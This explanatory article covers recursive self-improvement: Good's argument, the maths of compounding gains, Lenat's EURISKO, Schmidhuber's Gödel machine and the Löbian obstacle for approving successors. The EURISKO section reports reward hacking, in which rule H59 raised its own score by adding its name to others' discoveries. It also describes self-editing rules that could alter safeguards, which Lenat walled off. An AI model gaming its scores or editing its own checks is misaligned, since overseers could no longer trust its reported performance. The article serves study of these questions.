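# Recursive self-improvement: AI that edits its own code and AI that builds its successors

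## The loop and the two ways it can run

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved system then makes the next improvement or helps to make it. The idea is about sixty years old, but apart from a few experiments it remained theoretical for most of that time, because hardly any program could do useful work on AI. In the 2020s language models learned to write software and run experiments, and AI companies began using them to build the next models. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, attributes the change to a set of abilities that together make the loop plausible: programming, mathematics, research, using tools, and working coherently for long periods.

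A system can improve itself, or it can help build a separate, better system that carries on the work. People call both "recursive self-improvement", which causes much of the confusion about whether the loop has begun.

### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is short enough to take line by line:

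1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result is an "intelligence explosion".

Line 1 is a definition, so nobody can dispute it, but it gives no reason to think that such a machine is possible. Line 2 is hard to deny. Line 3 is stronger than it looks, because if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself.

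The argument depends mainly on the step from line 3 to line 4. A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines, but the definition doesn't say how much better, and the explosion continues only if the difference is large enough. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is slightly more capable. The second must then be a better designer than the first, by enough to make up for the easy improvements being gone. That could fail in several ways. General ability might rise faster than design ability. Each new improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Or thinking might stop being what limits progress, since a designer that reasons a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for an experiment to finish or a chip to arrive. These possibilities don't refute Good, but they show that the explosion depends on quantities that the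 definition doesn't supply.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and was not picturing a program that edits its own code. He added: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also reads him as describing feedback in technological development, which can run through a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers without any one AI rewriting itself.

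### One gain, many gains, and a better improver

Suppose a model rewrites a slow piece of the software it runs on, and the software gets 10% faster, but this leads to no further improvements. That is self-improvement without a loop. The improver is whatever proposes and makes the changes in a given cycle, whether a program, a model, or a company's staff together with their models. Repeating the process does not necessarily create a loop, because an improver can keep making something else better without ever changing itself.

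*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) measured how much an AI model gains by revising its own program instead of starting again. A general-purpose model wrote programs for a simulated robot, for tasks such as stacking bowls, and revised each program over several rounds after reading a report of its failures. In eight runs, the researchers compared each revision with a program that the same model wrote from scratch in the same round, testing both on object arrangements the model had not been shown. The revision won in 26 of 34 rounds, and the average advantage was 15 percentage points. A smaller follow-up, three runs on one task, suggested that most of this advantage came from having the previous version to build on. Revisions made with the failure reports beat programs written from scratch by about 10 arrangements out of 45, and revisions made without the reports still beat them by almost 9.

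Improvements to the robot programs accumulated, but the model's ability to write them did not change. The paper has "recursive self-improvement" in its title, but it doesn't claim meta-level improvement, meaning a change that makes later changes better.

Several recent papers draw the line here. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses as its defining criterion whether a change that the system keeps affects how the next improvement is made. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, uses "self-evolution" for lasting changes that a system makes from its own experience, and reserves "recursive" for cases that also revise the improver.

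Telling the two apart in practice takes a controlled comparison, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes one. An improver that has learned from earlier repairs revises itself twice on the same budget, once with that knowledge and once without. The loop is recursive if the knowledge leads to a better revision, and if the revised improver also beats the one it came from on failures that neither has met before. This standard is demanding, since a rising score on a task would not meet it.

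Even a real loop need not go far. What matters is how each gain compares with the one before. Say the first cycle adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and follow three cases:

| Cycles completed | Each gain half the last | Equal gains | Each gain 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 132 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 1,133 |

If each gain is half the last, the total approaches 20 points but never reaches it. If the gains are equal, the total rises in a straight line, and if each gain is one and a half times the last, the total rises faster and faster. For a first gain of 10 points, with each later gain *k* times the last, the total after *n* cycles is 10(1 − *k*ⁿ)/(1 − *k*) for any *k* other than 1. When *k* is below 1, the total has a ceiling of 10/(1 − *k*).

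An improver can get better in every cycle and still produce shrinking gains, because the problems are getting harder faster than it is improving. If it improves just quickly enough to keep up, the curve may be a straight line. The columns therefore don't separate fixed improvers on the left from improving ones on the right. The curve alone can't show whether a loop is recursive, and recursion alone doesn't produce an explosion. Growth models express the balance between more research and harder problems through a return parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

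The ratio can also change. If a loop gains 10, 15 and then 22.5 points in its first three cycles, it looks like a runaway process, but if each later gain is half the one before, the total gain levels off at 70 points.

The speed of a loop also depends on how long each cycle takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model with separate terms for how strongly better AI raises research productivity, how much harder improvement gets at the frontier, and how long a gain in capability takes to produce faster research. Two loops with the same gain per cycle would progress at very different speeds if one took a week per cycle and the other took two years.

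### The parts that can change

An improver can change several parts of a present-day AI system, and some changes take effect much faster than others.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. Because the harness is text, a model that can program can read it, rewrite it and try the new version, sometimes within minutes. Researchers often keep the model frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the harness changes.

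The weights are the numbers inside the neural network. Training sets them, and they determine most of what the model can do. A large model has billions of them, and neither a person nor a model can edit them the way one edits a program. Changing them usefully normally requires more training.

The training process produces the weights. It includes the data, the training code, the method for adjusting the weights and the scoring of the model's answers. An improvement to any of these has no effect until the next training run, but it can then change everything the resulting model does. Hardware takes even longer to improve, because although a model can help design a chip, the chip must be manufactured before anyone can train on it. Hardware also limits how fast the other parts can improve, since every experiment and training run uses compute, the processing power available to a developer.

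Few systems are designed to do all of this at once. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system meant to improve its model, store of knowledge, harness and learning process. The system raised its own performance on unseen tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, but the paper lists recursive improvement of the underlying models and the harness as ongoing work.

A second way to divide the same system is by what each part is for. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates the components that carry out a task from those that run only during improvement, such as the code that scores a robot's practice attempts. Changing the scoring code may be a meta-level improvement, but it isn't necessarily one, because some of the components that run during improvement are updated routinely by the existing process. A meta-level change has to alter the process itself, such as its objective, its update rule or how it chooses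 between candidates, and the alteration has to carry over to later rounds.

For robots that separation is fairly clear, since being good at picking up cups does not help anyone write training code. It is less clear for AI systems that write software. The skill that fixes a bug in a stranger's program can also fix a bug in the system's own harness, so a gain on the task may also be a gain in the improver. This is one reason so much of the work on recursive self-improvement uses coding agents. That work calls for some caution, though, because editing an AI system well takes more than fixing bugs, so a gain on the task may not make the system a better improver.

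### Self-modification and succession

In self-modification, a running system changes its own code, rules or weights, and the changed version does the work in the next cycle. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a whole in roughly this way: an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system both for its tasks and for further improvement.

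Succession means that one system designs, trains or helps to build a separate system, its successor. Conitzer's definition is of this type, with an AI creating a better AI, which in turn creates a better one.

The word "self" in "self-improvement" is a poor fit for an AI that builds its successor. If model A trains a better model B, A still has the same weights and abilities as before. The improvement is in the line of systems rather than in any one of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges this in a footnote, which gives "self" a purely structural meaning, namely that the process of improvement refers back to itself.

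Succession forms a loop only if the successor takes over the research, or at least does more of it or does it better than its predecessor. If a company has B answer customers' questions and leaves the research to A, it has a new system, but building the next one will be no easier. The same is true if B is better than A at almost everything except building AI. Self-modification needs no handover, because the improver and its product are the same system, but in succession someone has to give the research to the successor, and at present this is usually done by a company's staff.

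The line between an AI changing itself and building a replacement is not sharp. A program might copy its own code, edit and test the copy, and then switch over to it, which could be described either way. The loop depends on which version does the next round of work. The distinction matters more when a new model comes from a fresh training run, because nothing carries over by default, and it is an open question whether the new model will share the earlier system's goals.

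### Rival definitions

Some people in online AI forums distinguish "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement. In the easy version, which extends what companies already do, AI gets good enough at research to replace the people who develop AI, then builds new, better AI systems. In the hard version, which may be impossible for neural networks, a system changes its own design, not just its numerical weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. For example, a language model might replace one type of internal layer with another without losing anything it had learned.

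Other participants object that this is a continuum. A coding agent that writes most of the code for its own next version has not completed the loop, but it is already speeding up its own development, and it is unclear how far people must withdraw before that counts as recursive self-improvement. The objection seems right, and the labels are also incomplete. "Easy" roughly matches succession, but "hard" covers only an extreme form of self-modification. An agent that rewrites its own harness fits neither label, because it doesn't build a new model or change its own neural network.

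*When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The essay says this had not yet been achieved, but it describes gradual progress toward it. At first, people wrote everything themselves. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code out of chatbots. Later, agents edited whole files, and then agents began to run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The essay gives no date for the last stage, which it calls "closing the loop".

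Whether a laboratory's work counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on whether the term is defined by autonomy or by feedback. *From AGI to ASI* includes AI that helps with its own research and development, if the improved AI can then help more. Such a loop can compound even when people do much of the work. A system could also build its successor with no human help, but if that successor were barely better at AI research, it would add little to the next round of improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case and notes that more AI participation does not by itself show a sustained process.

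*The Last AI Built by Humans*, published in September 2026, sets out the most detailed scale of this kind. Yi Duan, Ying Liu and their colleagues are a group of 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the scale's five levels. At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 it decides what to learn next and how to adapt once it is in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

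The researchers sorted 491 papers on this ladder. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. The levels are based on what a system controls, so the small number at Level 5 doesn't show how much systems improve. A Level 5 system might redesign its improvement process once and gain very little. The researchers consider sustained gains over successive generations of models an open problem. Even at Level 5, people can still set objectives, protect the tests and veto a release.

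*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older scale, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that is closer to the distinction that matters for Good's argument. Its lowest level is self-modification, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code to avoid detection without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement increases the system's ability to improve itself.

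### Three questions for any case

With this many definitions in use, the label on a system settles very little. Three questions settle more.

A cycle of self-improvement might change a harness, a set of rules, the weights, or the training process, or it might produce a new model. The kind of change determines how far a gain can reach and how long the next cycle will take.

Showing that the system making the changes also got better at making them requires comparing the old improver with the new one on the same kind of problem and with the same resources. A higher score on a task doesn't show this.

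The loop sometimes stops because the ideas, the compute or the patience of the people involved runs out. Often, whether it stops or continues depends on the acceptance test, the rule for keeping or discarding a proposed change, which may be a proof, a benchmark score or a person's decision. A strict test can halt the loop by rejecting nearly every change, while a loose one allows reward hacking, where a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A loop can run this way for many cycles without improving anything of value.

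## EURISKO: a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules

EURISKO was a program that explored a subject, such as set theory or chip design, by following rules of thumb, some of which could write and edit other rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 and later described it in two long papers. *EURISKO* (1983) sets out the design and results, and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) works through dozens of examples. Nearly everything known about how the program behaved comes from Lenat.

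### AM, the program before it

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, the subject of Lenat's doctoral thesis. AM started with elementary set theory and 243 rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing which ideas to vary and which results to pursue. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found known theorems by noticing patterns in examples, but it didn't prove them.

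One of AM's discoveries began with a test for whether two sets are equal. The test took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated. AM tried a version without the check, which removed one element from each set until one of them ran out. This version came out true whenever the sets were the same size, which led AM to the idea of a set's size, and so towards number.

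AM made fewer discoveries the longer it ran, because its heuristics suited sets and gave poor guidance on the concepts it had since built up. In Lenat's example, AM could not tell in advance that unique factorisation into primes would matter more than Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. People pick up new rules of thumb as they work in a new field, but AM's heuristics never changed. Lenat therefore decided to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

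### Rules stored as records

EURISKO kept each idea in a record with labelled fields, which Lenat called slots. The record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, listed what kind of thing it was, who entered it and when, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns.

A heuristic had the same sort of record. Its slots held a quick test of whether the rule might apply, a slower and fuller test, the actions to take, and data on how the rule had performed. Any heuristic that could edit a record could edit another heuristic or itself, and Lenat made no separate class of rules about rules.

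Lenat follows a rule labelled H12 through one such change:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a record like that, and put the job on the program's list of tasks.
2. When the task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the full test no more often than before, so the change had gained nothing.
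4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another ruled out generalising the quick test at all.
5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and kept score. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

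The surviving rule was about how to edit rules. It was a meta-level improvement if it made later edits better, but Lenat gives no figures for how many bad edits it prevented.

In another case, a heuristic edited itself. R26 proposed new concepts by comparing two slots of an existing one, and it used a lot of computer time. When R26 was applied to its own record, it produced a version that ran only when there was plenty of time to spare. The new version's worth rose while the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually retired the original. EURISKO had replaced part of itself with something better, at least by its own ratings.

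Lenat hoped that EURISKO would also rewrite its main control loop, which he had stored as records like the rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents later rewrote their own code, but EURISKO's attempts all ended in bugs. Lenat attributed this partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO is best known for winning at Traveller, a science-fiction game. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. The rules ran to over a hundred pages, and the battles took little skill, so fleet design usually decided the result.

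Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage, ships and game playing, and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and wrote candidate rules that would have favoured the winner. It made changes at random at first, but soon used these rules to guide them.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with large numbers of small weapons. Most rivals brought about twenty big ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5 in the first exchange of fire, but after four exchanges EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again, this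 time with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour.

Lenat was finishing his paper that October and looked forward to a third tournament. According to an article on EURISKO on the online forum LessWrong, the organisers told him they would cancel the event if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

Lenat and EURISKO developed the winning fleets together. By the time of the paper, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computer time on the fleets, much of it overnight. Each morning Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs, but he sometimes had to recognise a good one. For instance, it came across a fighter that could carry itself into battle without a carrier ship, but rated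 the idea too low.

The 1982 win is the better evidence that EURISKO had learned something about designing fleets. The new rules had made many of its best designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One was to go almost, but not quite, to an extreme, and it quickly led to a ship with practically no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet. Nobody ran a second copy of EURISKO on the 1982 rules without those heuristics, which would have settled whether they helped.

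Lenat openly said that the program had found loopholes in the game and very little about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule they couldn't see what it was doing so well. When they watched it run, they saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high rating.

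This is an early case of reward hacking. EURISKO gave each heuristic a number for its worth, which was supposed to reflect what the heuristic contributed, and used it to decide which heuristics to run and which to drop. H59 raised its number without contributing anything. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might invent their own concepts and standards, calls such rules parasitic and describes them as capturing the criterion that scored them.

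EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he put a small body of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. This slightly limited the program's ability to change itself but kept its scores meaningful. H59 was fairly easy to catch because its rating was nearly the highest possible. A rule that inflated its own rating less might have lasted much longer.

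In a stranger fault, EURISKO produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was among the first it deleted, which corrected the fault.

### Why good changes became hard to find

Lenat and John Seely Brown, who worked together at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* in 1984. They traced both the early successes and the later trouble to how the programs represented their ideas. Lenat had set out much of the argument the year before.

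AM defined each concept with a short program in the language Lisp. The program for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a definition of a list of lists, which is also a valid concept. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, small edits to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics, and AM didn't need to understand what it was editing. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

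Blind edits stopped succeeding by luck as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because such an edit usually breaks code that long. Heuristics were harder to edit from the start. In the first versions of EURISKO, a heuristic had just two main slots, IF and THEN, and many of these slots held more than a page of code, so edits almost always produced useless rules.

Over about six years, Lenat split IF and THEN into dozens of narrower slots. When many rules ended by printing something, he made a slot for final printing and moved that code there. The average code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce good heuristics again.

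However, this repair had to continue, because each new subject needed its own slots. EURISKO could define some of these itself. For example, when the list of parts in its chip designs grew unwieldy, it divided them into gates, wires and other kinds. Lenat estimated that the program needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and expanding the set of slots became a main focus of his later work on EURISKO.

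EURISKO's yield in well-explored subjects was still low. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which Lenat counted 11 as valuable new heuristics and 7 as useful new slots. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought earlier mathematicians might have left little to find there, or he might have organised the mathematics too rigidly.

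Lenat's 1983 papers optimistically present EURISKO as a program that had started to work. But its gains never accelerated, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, an attempt to write down millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge for a computer to reason with. Alex_Altair and colleagues link the change to the number of concepts and starting heuristics that people had to enter for each new subject. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled the hopes that AM had raised and observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

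### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what was missing

EURISKO came up again in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether self-improving AI would advance suddenly. Their exchange is collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, so he needed to explain why it hadn't taken off. He said its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules. It lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options in a search. If he was right, we can infer little from the fading of EURISKO's loop about a loop with a much more capable improver.

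Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found plausible. MinibearRex, in *Seq Rerun I Heart CYC*, summarises it as the view that AI architecture is overrated. On this account, AI programs lacked knowledge, and they learned slowly because they knew so little. No clever redesign would set off an intelligence explosion, because a great deal of knowledge would have to build up first. One reader objected that people begin life knowing very little and still learn almost everything they know within a lifetime.

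Lenat's papers contain some evidence for each side. The H12 episode suggests that EURISKO lacked insight, because it swapped AND for OR without understanding what the quick test was for. Lack of knowledge seems to be the 146 Traveller concepts' lesson, since Lenat had to enter them by hand. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the program's success rate rose when Lenat spread the same information over more slots, which added neither insight nor facts. That result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that architecture hardly matters. Cyc's later history gives Hanson's side little support either, since some forty years of entering knowledge did not produce the general intelligence that Lenat wanted.

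### What outsiders have been able to check

The tournament wins were public. Lenat cites a Traveller magazine's report of the 1981 results, which lists the whole fleet. Players on a Traveller forum still recall the win and the rule change in a thread called *Eurisko Lives*.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in 1987 that AM was a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. At MIT, Haase wrote a new program called Cyrano, modeled on EURISKO. Cyrano also got from set theory to numbers, which supports Lenat's account of AM's kind of discovery but not his account of the tournaments. Lenat shared little of EURISKO's code, and in later decades he said he had kept no copy.

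The code turned up after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how a search in November 2023 for file names printed in Lenat's thesis led to an archive of old Stanford computer files. Lenat's directories, which were password-protected while he was alive, contained AM, EURISKO and files on Traveller. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, has since published a copy that runs on a revived version of the original Lisp system, with instructions for starting it.

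Anyone can now read EURISKO's rules and watch them edit one another, but repeating the Traveller work would be much harder. EURISKO did that work on Xerox machines, and the memory files from Lenat's office at Xerox, which held whatever the program had built up over the years, are probably gone. A rerun would also lack Lenat, who decided each morning which heuristics to keep.

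## The Gödel machine: changing only what is proved better

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but does so only once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. It would not need a person to choose which changes to keep, as Lenat did each morning with EURISKO's new rules. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. Schmidhuber groups EURISKO with other self-modifying programs, some of them his own, that judged changes by experience and had no guarantee of favouring the best ones.

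### The design

The machine begins with two programs that share its computing time. The solver works on the machine's task, such as steering a robot, and can be any existing learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the machine's software, including the searcher itself.

The designer also supplies a utility function, a formula that turns the machine's goal into a number. In the standard version this is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time *t* to the end of its life at time *T*:

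*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

E is the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its surroundings, and *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could use to earn reward, so the formula already accounts for the reward lost by searching.

To prove anything about its future, the machine needs axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

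- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the costs of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs. One example adds 3 to the total reward whenever a particular two-bit input reads 11.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about how the surroundings respond.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.
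- Initial-state axioms describe the starting contents of memory, including the machine's own software. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, giving more time to those with a higher starting probability.
2. A technique builds a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, an observed fact about the machine's memory, or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, which keeps invalid steps out.
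3. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite, which may change any of the software.
4. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It has to be a "target theorem", which states that running the rewrite at a given moment yields higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing the search.
5. If it is, and the given moment has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite.

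The comparison in step 4 can reject a rewrite that would help. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 time steps and earns 1 unit of reward per step. At step 100 it finds rewrite A, which would raise the rate to 2. If its searcher is left unchanged, it will find rewrite B, which would raise the rate to 3, after another 200 steps. Waiting for B yields 200 × 1 + 700 × 3 = 2,300 units. If A erases the searcher, the machine will never find B, and running A yields 900 × 2 = 1,800. The target theorem is then false, even though A would double the machine's earnings from step 100 on. If A leaves the searcher intact, the machine can run A now and B later, which yields 200 × 2 + 700 × 3 = 2,500, so A passes.

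A rewrite thus gets credit for the later rewrites it makes possible and loses credit for those it prevents. The acceptance test therefore covers meta-level improvement, and the machine needs no separate program to improve the improver. The machine could also change its utility function if the new one was better by the standard of the old one. It could even prove that it should stop improving. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its own proof searcher if repeating one simple action earns the most reward.

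### What the optimality theorem leaves open

Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem, applies once the machine has proved a target theorem about a rewrite. If the axioms don't lead to a contradiction, running that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof is that continuing the search includes any rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that beats continuing the search also beats waiting for any other rewrite.

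"Globally optimal" is a strong term for a rewrite that is better than waiting but not necessarily the best program anyone could write. The rewrite's real value also depends on the axioms being true, not just consistent. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. The machine would then have to skip that rewrite, even though it was an improvement. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since Lenat made EURISKO work better by splitting its rules into smaller slots, without first proving that the change would help.

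Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that no automatic acceptance test can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any given test, they construct a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. The Gödel machine misses good rewrites in order to avoid bad ones.

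A useful proof may also exist but take far too long to find. Schmidhuber shows that the starting searcher is as fast as any proof technique, up to a constant factor of roughly 1 divided by the technique's starting probability. If a language has 10 possible instructions, all equally likely, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A proof that this technique could write in one second might take the searcher 10²⁰ seconds, or about three trillion years. Better starting probabilities would shorten the search. The machine can also replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher has proved that the switch is worthwhile.

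Some proofs should be much easier. The machine needs to show only which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility, so Schmidhuber expects it could easily justify doubling the speed of part of its searcher. He also describes a machine that starts with a long calculation when it could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever. A short proof would show that it should stop calculating and press the lever.

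### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses the practical problem of building one. Bas Steunebrink later described his progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI.

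By then Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can read and change its own source, its variables and the record of what it is doing. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances per second to stop and inspect itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

The reasoning was unfinished. Steunebrink was still writing a formal description of how Sleight runs that a program inside Sleight could use in proofs. Automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject does not change, but a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes its own theorem prover. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

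A later theoretical paper, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, matches a scheme for self-improving language models to the Gödel machine and transfers the optimality theorem to that scheme. The theorem still covers only changes backed by a certified proof, and the match doesn't make those proofs easier to find.

### Löb's theorem

If a machine replaces its proof searcher, the new searcher will make further changes based on its own proofs, so the old version needs some assurance that those proofs will be reliable. Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955, limits how far a formal theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

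Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement in its language. Löb showed that *T* can prove the sentence "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only if *T* can already prove *P*, even though the sentence expresses only confidence in *T*.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".

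1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Because *T* can check proofs, it also proves that it proves *L*. Together with *L*, this gives a proof of *P*.
2. *T* is strong enough to carry out step 1, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
4. That sentence is *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
5. By step 1, *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is "0 = 1", then "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that *T* is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so the difficulty isn't confined to idealised machines.

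### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson about EURISKO, and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve similar agents. They call this "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if theory *T* proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which would follow the same rule and use the same theory. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what B will face, and if it could work out everything B would do, it would have little use for B. It has to argue in general terms:

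1. B will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. The argument fails at line 2, because A can use that line only if *T* proves it for every action B might consider. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that all those actions are safe, including the disastrous ones. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, A can't approve B in this way, even though B's reasoning is no worse than A's.

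The problem arises because A has to approve B's judgements in advance. If B presented a finished proof that some action was safe, A could check it line by line and reach the same conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes endorsing one judgement from endorsing every judgement another agent might make. A self-modifying machine must do the latter for its successor, but it can't do so even for its own present reasoning.

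The simplest repair gives A a stronger theory than B. Start with *T*₀, the standard axioms of set theory. Form *T*₁ by adding axioms that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. Form *T*₂ by adding the same axioms about *T*₁, and *T*₃ by adding them about *T*₂. Four generations then go like this:

1. The first agent uses *T*₃, which includes the axiom that *T*₂'s theorems are true. It can approve a successor that acts on proofs in *T*₂.
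2. The second agent uses *T*₂ and can approve a successor that uses *T*₁.
3. The third agent uses *T*₁ and can approve a successor that uses *T*₀.
4. The fourth agent uses *T*₀, which has no axiom of this kind. It can't approve a fifth agent by the same argument.

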